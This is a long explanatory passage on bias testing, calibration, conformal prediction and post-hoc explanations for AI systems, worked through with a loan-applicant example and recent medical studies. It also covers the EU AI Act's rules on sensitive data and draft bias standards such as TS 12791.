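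One condition is that no other party may receive or access the sensitive data. This seems to prevent the software company from giving its ethnicity data to the lender, or to an independent auditor who wants to repeat the test. The auditor may have to work from totals that the company calculated.

Privacy bodies worried about the opposite risk, that too many organisations would collect such data. According to the National Law Review, the EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and the EDPS, advised in January 2026 that the processing should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope. The final text permits many more organisations to process the data, but it keeps the words "strictly necessary" and applies the original conditions to all of them. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, still lists special category data among the areas where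 the amendment weakens or complicates safeguards.

### Wrong outcomes and changed conditions

All the measures except the selection rate compare the model's answer with a recorded outcome, so they inherit any bias in that record. Suppose staff had not reconciled the banks' definitions of default, so that group B's records used the 90-day cut-off and group A's the 180-day one. Of the 400 recorded defaulters in group B, perhaps 100 paid late but would have counted as good payers at the other bank. If the model flagged 60 of those 100, only 180 of its 400 flags would be right by group A's standard. By that standard, the predictive value in group B would be 45%, not 60%, and the false positive rate would be 220 of 700, or 31.4%. The original test would have found equal predictive value only because the two banks defined default differently.

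COMPAS raises a similar problem, because courts and police record only the offences they find out about. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, more of its residents will appear to reoffend. A bias test on past loans also provides no direct evidence about the applicants whom earlier lenders refused, who were the most likely to suffer from past discrimination.

A test's results also apply only to the threshold and population that the testers used. If the software company tested its model at a threshold of 20% and the lender sets the threshold at 15%, every figure in the table above changes. ISO/IEC warns that distribution shift can alter a system's bias too. A recession that hits one group's jobs harder would change that group's base rate and probably its false positive rate. Detecting these changes requires new outcome data, which for loans may arrive years after the decision.

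### Tests for language models

A credit model has a fixed set of inputs and one output, so testers can fill in the four classes. A language model takes and returns free text, and the same model may screen job applications and answer medical questions. Often no correct answer is on record, and the model may respond differently to repeats of the same request.

Testers therefore often compare a model's answers to requests that differ only in a person's name. For example, they might ask whether to interview a candidate and attach the same CV each time, once with a name common among white Americans and once with a name common among black Americans. They run each version many times and compare how often the model recommends an interview. Since nothing else differs, a consistent gap must come from the name. Testers need no sensitive data about real people and no record of who turned out to be a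 good employee, and they can easily generate thousands of cases. However, running ten CVs a thousand times each measures the gap precisely only for those ten, and it may differ for other CVs.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) used this approach in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* to test commercial and open models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. Earlier experiments had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove bias from hiring decisions. But when Karvonen and Marks added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups despite the anti-bias instructions. Where differences appeared, they favoured black over white candidates and women over men. The models also responded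 to subtler cues, such as the college a candidate had attended, so deleting names from CVs would not have been enough to remove the bias.

The models in that study are old, and newer ones may behave differently. But adding details changed the results even though the models and the task stayed the same. A good score on hiring is therefore weak evidence about lending or medical advice. Results may differ even more between real work and standard benchmarks such as BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when the text doesn't contain the answer. A developer can train a model to reply "not enough information" to such questions without changing how it ranks CVs. A deployer needs a test on its own task, with its own instructions and realistic documents.

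Name swapping also covers less than the error-rate measures. A model whose output doesn't depend on names may still misinterpret applications written in a second language, and a test that changes only the name can't detect this because the language is the same in every copy. Names can suggest age, class or country of birth as well as ethnicity, so testers can't always tell which of these affected the output.

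However, the method can be applied to one person. This use comes closer to a case guarantee than the other tests described here. If a lender uses a language model to assess applications, an investigator could rerun a refused applicant's file many times with a different name. A consistent change in the answer would be good evidence that her name affected her case. If the answer stayed the same, the investigator would have ruled out only the name, and the model might still have reacted to her address or her college.

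### What the standards ask for

TS 12791 applies to models that classify cases or estimate numbers, such as a credit model, although ISO/IEC's final draft also recommends testing generative AI with benchmarks and with requests in which one group is swapped for another. The specification requires an organisation to identify the groups at risk, which may include combined groups, and to decide before testing how large an error it will tolerate. The organisation must justify these limits and, where they concern the system's outputs, express them as numbers. The draft gives a maximum false positive or false negative rate as an example.

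To test for bias, the organisation checks the data for each group, including whether missing values are evenly spread. It tests the model on separate data, compares the quality of the results between groups, and tries extreme inputs from each group at risk. It must also test the complete system, because data preparation or screen design can introduce bias that the model alone doesn't have. If correctness differs between groups, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain why. The test report must state when the organisation will repeat the tests.

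The draft doesn't name the measure to use or the largest acceptable gap. The company could choose predictive value, set a tolerance of 5 points, write down its reasons and pass, even though good payers in group B were refused more than two and a half times as often as those in group A. The company would have to disclose a difference in correctness, and the two groups differ in overall accuracy (84% and 68%), so an attentive lender would have a reason to ask questions. Still, TS 12791 mostly guarantees that the organisation followed a process of setting a limit and testing against it.

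The draft also lists ways to reduce bias, and some of them implicitly commit the developer to one measure. In one, developers train a second model to guess each person's group from the first model's predictions, and keep adjusting the first model until the second one fails. This pushes the groups towards equal selection rates. But in any group, the selection rate (the share flagged) times PPV equals the base rate times TPR, because both products give the share of the group that the model correctly flags. If groups with unequal base rates have equal selection rates, their PPV and TPR cannot both be equal, so a developer who uses this technique accepts a gap in at least one of them.

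*Standardised bias?*, an article on European standards bodies and the AI Act, stresses that TS 12791 is a technical specification and not a full standard, although the European committee has adopted it. The committee is writing its own standard, prEN 18283, to support Article 10 of the Act. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), prEN 18283 covers bias testing, fairness measures and ways to reduce bias. The draft data standard, prEN 18284, makes a binding reference to prEN 18283, so a provider who follows the data standard will also have to deal with the bias standard.

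The project page for DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the German edition of the draft, describes its subject as bias in the data and bias from the algorithm's design, where the provider and deployer do not want it "according to their specification of the AI system". ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European trade union confederation, similarly describes it as bias that the provider or deployer does not intend. Under this wording, if a lender deliberately specifies a model that penalises career breaks, the resulting disadvantage to women might count as intended and fall outside the draft's scope. Article 10 has no exception for intended bias, since it covers any bias likely to lead to unlawful discrimination.

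The text is not final. ETUC reported in February 2026 that the working group hoped to send it to the Commission by mid-June. Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July, and DIN dates its draft edition to November. An imperfect credit model cannot have exactly equal false positive rates, true positive rates and predictive values across groups that default at different rates, so the final version cannot require all of these. The committee will have to choose among the measures, allow some difference between groups, or leave the choice to the provider.

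## Uncertainty estimates with a statistical guarantee

An uncertainty estimate comes with a single output, so it seems closer to what the refused applicant wants than a bias test, which compares groups. Her score of 31% is already such an estimate. How much she can learn from it depends on where the uncertainty comes from and how the developer checked the number.

### Noise and lack of data

Part of the uncertainty is noise in the outcome, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. Two borrowers with identical files can have different outcomes because one loses her job, and no amount of past data will show which one. The rest, epistemic uncertainty, comes from a lack of data, and more records would reduce it.

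An ordinary model can give the same 31% estimate whether it has data on 10,000 past borrowers much like the applicant or on only 13, of whom 4 defaulted. With 10,000, the true default rate for such people is almost certainly between 30% and 32%, and the remaining uncertainty about the applicant is noise. With 13, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%.

Machines that act in the physical world have further sources of uncertainty. Rueß and Burton mention lens flare that distorts a camera image and manhole covers that cause false radar reflections. They describe the sources as entangled, and in practice developers can rarely say how much each contributes. The methods below compare a model's total uncertainty estimate with actual outcomes, without separating the sources.

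### Calibration

To state calibration formally, write f(X) for the score of a person with inputs X, and Y = 1 if that person defaults. A model is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = s for every score s that the model gives.

Few people share exactly the same score, so testers sort the test cases into bins of similar scores. For each bin they compute the average score and the share of people who defaulted. A reliability diagram plots the second number against the first. If the model is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean that the model overstates the risk. The lender's 10,000 test loans might look like this:

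| Score | Loans | Average score | Share that defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 7,000 | 3% | 3% (210) |
| 10% to 20% | 1,500 | 14% | 12.7% (190) |
| 20% to 40% | 900 | 28% | 30% (270) |
| 40% and above | 600 | 50% | 55% (330) |

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between the two percentages, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |average score − share that defaulted|

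Here it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.15 × 1.3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.06 × 5, or about 0.7 percentage points (0.007 on the scale from 0 to 1 that most papers use). This is a good result, but the average hides a gap of 5 points among the riskiest borrowers. The figure also depends on the bins, since wide bins can hide errors and narrow ones may contain too few cases for a reliable measurement.

A calibrated model can still be useless. About 10% of these borrowers defaulted, so a model that gave every applicant a score of 10% would have a calibration error of zero but wouldn't help the lender tell them apart. Koyun (2026) found a similar case in *PRISM*, a benchmark of models that classify tissue images. On three datasets, with very few labelled training images, a classifier built on the general-purpose image model CLIP ranked last of eight at telling tissue types apart but first on calibration. On one of these datasets,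 it put 92% of the test images in a single class, and Koyun concluded that it was well calibrated largely "because it commits to almost nothing".

Testers therefore also measure how well a model ranks people. The most common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen good payer. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

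Even a calibrated model with a high AUC may not give the applicant's own risk. Suppose one model uses only income and gives her 12%, because 12% of people with her income default. Another also uses her repayment history and gives her 31%. Both can be perfectly calibrated, because each gives the correct default rate for the group it puts her in. The second is more informative, but a third model with still more data might give her 8%. Calibration is a guarantee about populations, so no reliability diagram can establish that 31% is her own probability of default.

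### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction uses a model's scores to produce a set of possible answers that contains the true one a chosen share of the time. The common version, split conformal prediction, dates from the early 2000s. Barber, Candès and colleagues explain how it works and what it cannot do in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019).

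The loans above make a poor illustration, because 90% of the borrowers repaid and the answer "repay" would be right 90% of the time for everyone. Suppose instead that the lender makes riskier loans, of which 30% end in default. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer sets aside 999 past loans that played no part in fitting the model. These are the calibration set.
2. For each loan, the developer takes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If a borrower with a default score of 31% repaid, the result is 0.31, and if she defaulted, it is 0.69. A high number means that the model had rated the actual outcome as unlikely.
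3. The developer chooses an error rate, say 10%, sorts the 999 numbers and takes the 900th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.75.
4. For a new applicant, the system computes the same number for each possible answer and keeps every answer at or below 0.75.

For our applicant, "repay" has the number 0.31 and "default" has 0.69, so her set contains both. An applicant with a score of 10% gets only "repay", because "default" would have 0.90. One with a score of 85% gets only "default". The set "both" is an admission that the model cannot rule out either answer at this error rate. (If the threshold is below 0.5, some applicants get an empty set, and the lender needs a rule for those too.)

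The guarantee is P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 0.9, where Y is the true answer for a person with inputs X and C(X) is the set for that person. It requires the 999 past loans and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new loan's number is then equally likely to take any place from 1st to 1,000th when all 1,000 are ranked. So it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case it does not exceed the threshold and the set contains the true answer. For n calibration cases and an error rate α, the threshold is the number in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. With fewer than nine cases and an error rate of 10%, that position doesn't exist, and every set must contain all possible answers.

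The guarantee holds however poor the model is, but a poor model returns "both" more often. The method also works for quantities. A doctor predicting a fall in blood pressure would measure how far off past predictions were and add a margin based on those errors on either side of the new prediction.

The assumption is hard to satisfy in practice. All 999 loans went to accepted applicants, so strictly speaking the 90% guarantee applies only to new applicants like them. It also stops holding if a recession makes default more common.

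### The spread around 90%

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but the developer draws only one. By chance, its 999 loans may be slightly easier to predict than usual, which makes the threshold too low and the prediction sets too small. Across possible calibration sets, the lender's true coverage has a standard deviation of about √(0.9 × 0.1/n), where n is the number of calibration loans. For 999 loans this is just under one percentage point, so true coverage will usually lie between 88% and 92%. With 99 loans, the range widens to roughly 83% to 95%. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) cautions that coverage in one real deployment can fall below the stated level.

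A small shortfall is therefore no sign that something went wrong. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, researchers calibrated on 1,000 blood cell images and tested on another 1,000 from the same collection. Coverage was 90.2% for a target of 90%, and 94.6% for a target of 95%. A lender that wants to be 95% sure of getting at least 90% coverage can take roughly the 916th smallest number instead of the 900th, which makes the sets somewhat larger.

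### Who bears the errors

The guarantee applies to average coverage across all applicants, so coverage can differ greatly between groups. If the sets contain the true outcome for 95% of a group that makes up nine-tenths of applicants, and for only 45% of everyone else, overall coverage is still 90% (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45%). *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives a similar hypothetical example for skin disease, with 92% coverage for white patients and 62% for black patients. In the paper's own experiment on seven skin conditions, the sets covered ordinary moles too often and melanoma, which is dangerous, too rarely.

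Coverage can be especially low for rare outcomes. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested models that predicted deaths in intensive care from the records of 82 American hospitals. One model reached 89.5% coverage overall, but among the patients who died, only 16.1% had a prediction set that included death. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so the model could be wrong about most deaths and still come close to its target. When the researchers calibrated by both outcome and risk level, coverage among those who died rose to 90.8%, but 63.7% of all patients then got a set containing both survival and death. The lender whose borrowers repay 90% of the time faces the same choice between missing most defaulters and giving many applicants no usable answer.

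The guarantee doesn't cover single-answer sets on their own, so a lender can't rely on it when acting only on those sets and sending the rest to a loan officer. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a system with two possible answers can meet a 90% guarantee by returning "both" for 90% of cases and a single wrong answer for the other 10%, which makes every single-answer set wrong. Real systems are usually more accurate on single-answer sets, because the model is more confident there, but conformal prediction doesn't ensure this. Mehrtens and colleagues instead recommend selective classification, which directly calibrates the error rate among accepted cases. Finding out whether loan officers decide better when they see such sets takes experiments with people.

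### Why coverage for each individual is out of reach

What the applicant would like is coverage for people exactly like her:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 0.9 for every x.

Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues restate the result for predictions of a quantity: a method that guarantees such coverage for every possible distribution of the data gives intervals of infinite expected length at almost every x, except at values that many people share exactly. When there are only two possible answers, the equivalent is a set that always contains both.

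If the lender records income to the euro, along with dozens of other details, no past borrower will match the applicant on all of them. People with exactly her details might then behave quite differently from people with almost the same details, and the data could not show whether they do. A method that must be right in every possible case has to allow for this, so it cannot rule anything out.

Barber and colleagues then asked whether a weaker promise was possible. Suppose a doctor wants 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of patients, whatever defines the subgroup. A crude way to get this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. At most 0.5% of all patients then get an interval that misses the true value, and even if they all belong to the same tenth, the error rate in that tenth is at most 5%. The intervals will usually be very wide. Their main theorem shows that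 no method can do essentially better than this if it must work for all such subgroups and all distributions.

Despite this result, developers can still make useful predictions for individuals if they add assumptions. If risk changes smoothly, so that people with similar files have similar chances of default, a method can approach individual coverage as the data grow. The guarantee to the applicant then depends on the smoothness assumption, which the lender can't fully check from its records. I think the result is the most important one in this section for anyone drafting a safety requirement, because a rule that demanded a 90% guarantee for each person, with no assumptions, would in effect demand uninformative prediction sets.

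### Partial remedies

**Coverage by group.** Developers can promise coverage for a limited number of groups that they define in advance. They repeat the procedure within each group to get a separate threshold. The calibration cases and new cases must be exchangeable within every group, and each group needs enough cases. With 200 past borrowers from group B, coverage for that group will usually be between 86% and 94%. Combining traits to define groups, such as older minority women, soon leaves too few cases. The lender must also know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, whereas a bias test requires this only for the test data.

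You and colleagues tried this with groups defined by whether a hospital had recorded a certain measurement. Across six combinations of dataset and model, the worst gap between actual and target coverage shrank by a median of 1.9 percentage points. But when they looked at individual hospitals in the 82-hospital data, the improvement was smaller for all three models, and for one the gap grew slightly. This is partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out when hospitals are pooled. If one hospital has 95% coverage for a group and another has 85%, the pooled figure matches the 90% target.

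**Reweighting.** If the mix of applicants has changed, developers can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new applicants. Suppose self-employed people make up 10% of the calibration set but 30% of current applicants. Each of their loans then gets a weight of 3, and every other loan gets a weight of about 0.78. Developers need a good estimate of these ratios, and the calibration set must include every type of current applicant. Reweighting also assumes that people with the same file still default at the same rate. This holds when only the mix of applicants changes, but not in a recession, when people with the same file default more often.

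**Online adjustment.** Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021 to correct the error rate continually as outcomes come in. After each case t, the system updates its working error rate:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (0.1 − miss(t))

Here miss(t) is 1 if the set left out the true answer and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.9 percentage points, which enlarges the next sets, and each success raises it by 0.1 points. These changes cancel out when one case in ten is a miss, so average coverage approaches 90% in the long run even if the data keep changing. The method works without exchangeability, but it needs prompt outcomes, and a lender may wait years for them. Misses can also cluster in a bad month even when the long-run average is on target. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested the method on business data from the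 COVID-19 pandemic. Without adjustment, models with coverage near 90% in validation ended up with coverage between 12% and 100%. Online adjustment brought the average back, but the sets became much less informative.

**Conformal risk control** chooses the threshold so that the expected loss, and not only the share of misses, stays within a limit. A lender might count an overlooked default as a loss of 1 and an overlooked repayment as 0.2. The loss must have a known maximum and must never increase when a set gets larger. With a maximum loss of 1, a limit of 0.1 and 999 calibration cases, the developer picks the smallest sets for which (total loss + 1)/1,000 is at most 0.1. If every miss counts as 1, this allows 99 misses and the threshold is again the 900th smallest number. The method still assumes exchangeability, so the limit is not guaranteed to hold in a recession.

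### Measurements in new hospitals

The best recent evidence on what happens when exchangeability fails comes from medicine, because researchers can test one hospital's model on another hospital's records. In several studies, models still ranked patients well after their probabilities had become wrong.

Lam, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, fitted a model of severe tooth loss to a large American health survey from 2016 and applied it unchanged up to 2024. The AUC barely changed, from 0.864 to 0.850, but only 79 cases occurred for every 100 the model predicted in 2024. Severe tooth loss had become rarer, and the model's predictions had not fallen to match. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a thyroid cancer model had an AUC of almost 0.90 on patients from elsewhere, but only 61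 cases occurred for every 100 predicted. Such errors matter wherever someone applies a fixed threshold. If a credit model predicted 100 defaults for every 79 that occurred, at every score, a borrower with a predicted risk of 24% would have a real risk of about 19%, and a lender with a threshold of 20% would refuse her by mistake.

Correcting the probabilities before release does not reliably help. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw output by a constant T, which pulls probabilities towards 50% if T is above 1 and pushes them towards 0% or 100% if it is below 1. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two models on chest X-rays from Stanford and tested them on X-rays from Boston. They fitted T on 202 Stanford images, on which the models seemed too cautious, so T was below 1. On the Boston images, this correction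 hardly changed the calibration error, which was as high as 0.18. But it made both models more confident in their wrong answers for both conditions tested, in one case raising average confidence from 72% to 76%. Koyun also found that a temperature fitted at the original site did harm when the model transferred badly. Developers cannot solve this by choosing the correction that works best on familiar data, because for most of the eye-image models in *MVC-Bench* (2026), the ranking of calibration methods on familiar data was a poor guide to their ranking on new data.

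Prediction sets have also failed, to very different degrees. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, tested five kidney disease models from a hospital in India on 97 patients in Boston. Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, used one collection of photographs to train and calibrate models that grade diabetic eye disease, and two others to test them. This study's figures for new data below come from one of the test collections, IDRiD, which an Indian eye clinic supplied. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* covers skin photographs taken with different devices. All three studies aimed for prediction sets that contain the correct answer 90% of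 the time.

| Study | Coverage on data like the calibration set | Coverage on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Eniolade, kidney disease | 80% to 98% | 21% to 25% |
| Hasan and colleagues, eye disease (one model, simplest method) | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*, skin lesions | 90.4% | 84.2% |

The kidney result is an extreme case. Eniolade designed the study as a stress test, seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, and only 24% of patients there had kidney disease, compared with 63%. The eye study is closer to ordinary use, but its average hides how low coverage was for severe disease, only 30.2% on the new photographs. Severe cases made up about 5% of the training images but 18% of the new ones. When Hasan and colleagues allowed only sets of neighbouring grades, such as "moderate or severe", coverage for severe disease rose to 71%, still well short of 90%.

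Testing a model at one new site gives little information about how it will perform at the next. In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026) took a model from Boston that predicts deaths in intensive care and applied it, without retraining, to patients in Bern and Amsterdam. Its AUC was 0.87 in Bern but 0.49 in Amsterdam, which is no better than guessing.

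The most dependable fix is to recalibrate with cases from the new site. Mehrtens and colleagues restored coverage this way with 1,000 new tissue images. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* (Yasar, Yagin and colleagues, 2026) compared recalibration with some of the other remedies on pancreatic tumours. With a coverage target of 95%, ordinary split conformal prediction, reweighting and conformal risk control all reached only about 85% on tumours from a second collection. Tripling the number of calibration cases from the first collection did not reliably fix this. Calibrating with just 37 cases from the second collection raised coverage to 98%, but the system would then have referred about 61% of tumours to a specialist as undecided. With a target of 90%, risk control using the same 37 cases would have referred 26%.

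The researchers already had the correct answers for these tumours. A lender that wants to recalibrate in a recession has to wait until it knows the outcomes of enough recent loans, and the recession may be over by then.

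## Explanations computed from a model

While the lender waits for enough outcomes to recalibrate its model, it can already give the refused applicant reasons for her score. Usually these are *post-hoc* explanations, which separate software computes from a finished model. A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for its share in the score. A *counterfactual explanation* names a change to the inputs that would have altered the decision. Both should have *faithfulness*, meaning that they reflect what actually produced the output. (Reasons that a language model writes for its own answers are a separate matter, which the next section covers.)

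### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP is the best-known attribution method. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in 2017. It divides a model's score among the inputs, using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players.

Suppose a very simple credit model uses only two facts about a person and gives these default scores:

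| | No late payments | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 5% | 19% |
| Lower income | 9% | 31% |

Our applicant has a lower income and a record of late payments, so she scores 31%. SHAP compares her with a reference group, here four past borrowers, one for each combination of income level and payment record.

1. The average score of the reference group is (5 + 9 + 19 + 31)/4 = 16%.
2. The software gives everyone in the group the applicant's income and leaves their payment records alone. The average becomes (9 + 31)/2 = 20%.
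3. It then does the reverse, giving everyone her late payments and leaving their incomes alone. The average is (19 + 31)/2 = 25%.
4. With both of her details in place, the score is 31%.
5. Income adds 4 points if the software puts it in first (16 to 20) and 6 points if it comes second (25 to 31), so its SHAP value is the average, 5. Late payments add 9 or 11 points, so their value is 10.

The explanation is therefore "16% on average, plus 5 for income, plus 10 for late payments". For d inputs, the value of input j is

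Φ(j) = Σ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)!/d! × (v(J ∪ j) − v(J))

The sum covers every set J of the other inputs, and v(J) is the average score when everyone has the applicant's values for the inputs in J. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in J come before j. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets, so the software usually uses a sample of them.

A SHAP value can differ from the effect of changing an input, although the two are easy to confuse. The applicant's income has a SHAP value of 5, but if she had a higher income and the same payment record, her score would fall by 12 points to 19%, below the lender's 20% threshold.

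### How software finds a counterfactual

Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, as a way to help people understand and contest decisions without opening up the model. For a person with inputs x, the software looks for the smallest change v that reverses the decision:

minimise ‖v‖ subject to decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

The developer must decide how to measure the size of a change, for example how many euros of income count as much as one year of age, and can exclude changes that nobody could make. In the table above, either a higher income or a clean payment record would get the applicant accepted. She can't undo her late payments, so a sensible lender would cite income. With a real model, there are too many possible changes to try them all, so the software uses shortcuts and may miss the smallest change that would alter the decision.

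Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the changed file through it once. The counterfactual is therefore a case guarantee, but only that the model would have accepted that exact file. It doesn't cover a slightly different file or show that the refusal was right.

### Why attributions cannot show which way to go

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a class of methods that includes the popular SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a positive attribution does not reliably mean that raising the input will raise the output. People often assume that it does.

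- *Completeness* means that the attributions add up to the person's score minus the average score of the reference group. In the example, 5 + 10 = 31 − 16.
- *Linearity* concerns models that simply add up a separate function of each input. In such a model, each input must get the attribution that its own function would give it alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that raising an input raises the output near the person's current value, and the alternative that raising it lowers the output. The user sees only the attributions and has to choose. Specificity is the chance that the user keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that the user rejects it when the alternative is true. Both refer to the model on which the user does worst. The theorem is

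specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin instead of reading the attributions gives a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, which already reaches this limit. No way of reading the attributions does better in the worst case.

A model with a single input shows why. Suppose the score depends only on savings, the applicant has €4,000 and scores 31%, and the reference group averages 16%. By completeness, the attribution of savings has to be 15 points. In one model, the score falls steadily as savings grow. In another, it rises until savings reach €8,000 and then drops steeply enough to bring the average back to 16%. The attribution is 15 points in both, but saving another €2,000 would help the applicant in the first model and hurt her in the second. By linearity, the argument extends to models with many inputs, because the other inputs can contribute nothing and savings must still get the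 same 15 points. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any attribution is compatible with any behaviour near the applicant, so even an input with an attribution of zero can have a strong effect there.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the person's value and that the reference group includes people outside the range in question. It also assumes that the model comes from a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the person with straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this condition.

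The theorem concerns the worst model in the class, and models trained on real data may behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval. They moved individual inputs by up to 10% of their range in each direction to see how the model responded, then checked whether the attributions would have predicted the response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as the gradient (the slope of the output at the person's own values), sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. The experiments support the theorem, but they are weaker evidence than the proof because the networks for the tables were small and the team used only 20 examples per dataset.

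Attributions do show the right direction if the model is linear, meaning that its output is a weighted sum of its inputs. The gradient is also reliable for very small changes, because it measures their effect, but few applicants want to know what one more euro would do. SHAP can fail even for very small changes, because it also depends on the scores of people very different from the applicant.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct method, which is to run the model many times. To find out whether savings matter, the lender can keep the rest of the applicant's file fixed and try different amounts. Suppose the score never changes by more than L per unit of the input, and the tester wants to detect any effect of at least ε within a distance δ. A test with n random values never reports an effect that isn't there, and its sensitivity is

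1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If the score can move by at most 1 point per €1,000, and the tester is looking for an effect of 1 point within €20,000, then 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, and 22 runs give a sensitivity of 90%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. In an example with ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues needed about 20,000 runs. But an applicant usually asks about one or two inputs, so a lender has little excuse for giving her an attribution instead of running the model to answer her question.

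### When an explanation carries information

The theorem covers one family of methods. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) studied several families, including counterfactuals, and asked whether an explanation reveals anything about a model that the decision alone doesn't.

The analysis starts with everything the applicant knows about the model in advance, for example that it is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a score. Many possible models fit this description. Once the applicant learns her score, she can rule out every model that would have scored her differently, and the explanation lets her rule out those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is *informative* if the remaining models allow fewer combinations of outcomes for other people than before. For instance, there are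 eight ways to accept or refuse three other applicants. If all eight are still possible after the explanation, and the same holds for practically any sample of people, the applicant has learned nothing about how the model behaves beyond her own case.

By this standard, counterfactuals and gradients are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be a decision tree of any size. Giving the applicant several explanations doesn't solve the problem. The methods become informative when the possible models are simple enough. SHAP works for trees with only a few splits, and counterfactuals work if there is a limit on how fast the score can change.

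A proven limit on how fast the score can change makes a counterfactual much more useful. Suppose a file with savings of €14,000 scores 16%, and the lender can prove that the score never moves by more than 1 point per €1,000 of savings. Then every amount between €11,000 and €17,000 scores at most 19%, and the applicant has a range to aim for instead of a single point. The same limit wouldn't remove the problem with SHAP, because Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds for models with such a limit.

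Most lenders' models are probably less erratic than these results allow for, but the applicant can't check this because she can't see the model. The provider can check it, which is a good reason to make the provider responsible for showing that an explanation supports the conclusions people will draw from it.

### An applicant with a $4,000 balance

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a document for the applicant. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She works out that if her income rises to $55,000, she can save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34.

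Her plan depends on assumptions that the bank never stated. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be fine, which the paper calls monotonicity, and that getting two years older and earning more won't affect the result, which the paper calls stability of the counterfactual. She may also expect the bank to give similar people similar advice.

All of this can be false even if the bank's statement is true. Suppose the bank uses a random forest, which averages the scores of many decision trees. Each tree splits the data at particular values, so the line between acceptance and refusal can be jagged. If a few past borrowers with modest incomes and large balances defaulted, the model might accept the applicant at $14,000 and refuse her at $16,000. If several trees have a cut-off at age 33, the file that scored 19% when she was 32 might score 21% when she is 34, so she could follow the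 advice exactly and be refused again.

An *explanation card* adds the missing conditions. The provider works out how far each input can change before the advice fails, and writes this in plain language next to the counterfactual. For this applicant, the provider might write that any balance of $14,000 or more is enough, but only until she turns 33. She would then know that her plan takes a year too long. If the card instead gave a range of only $13,900 to $14,300, she would know not to rely on the advice.

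The card printed in the paper is for someone else, an applicant in an old German credit dataset who has no savings. The recommendation is to have savings of 100 Deutschmarks. The advice also holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, a condition few people would guess. The card also includes a warning that a change in job or number of dependants may alter the decision.

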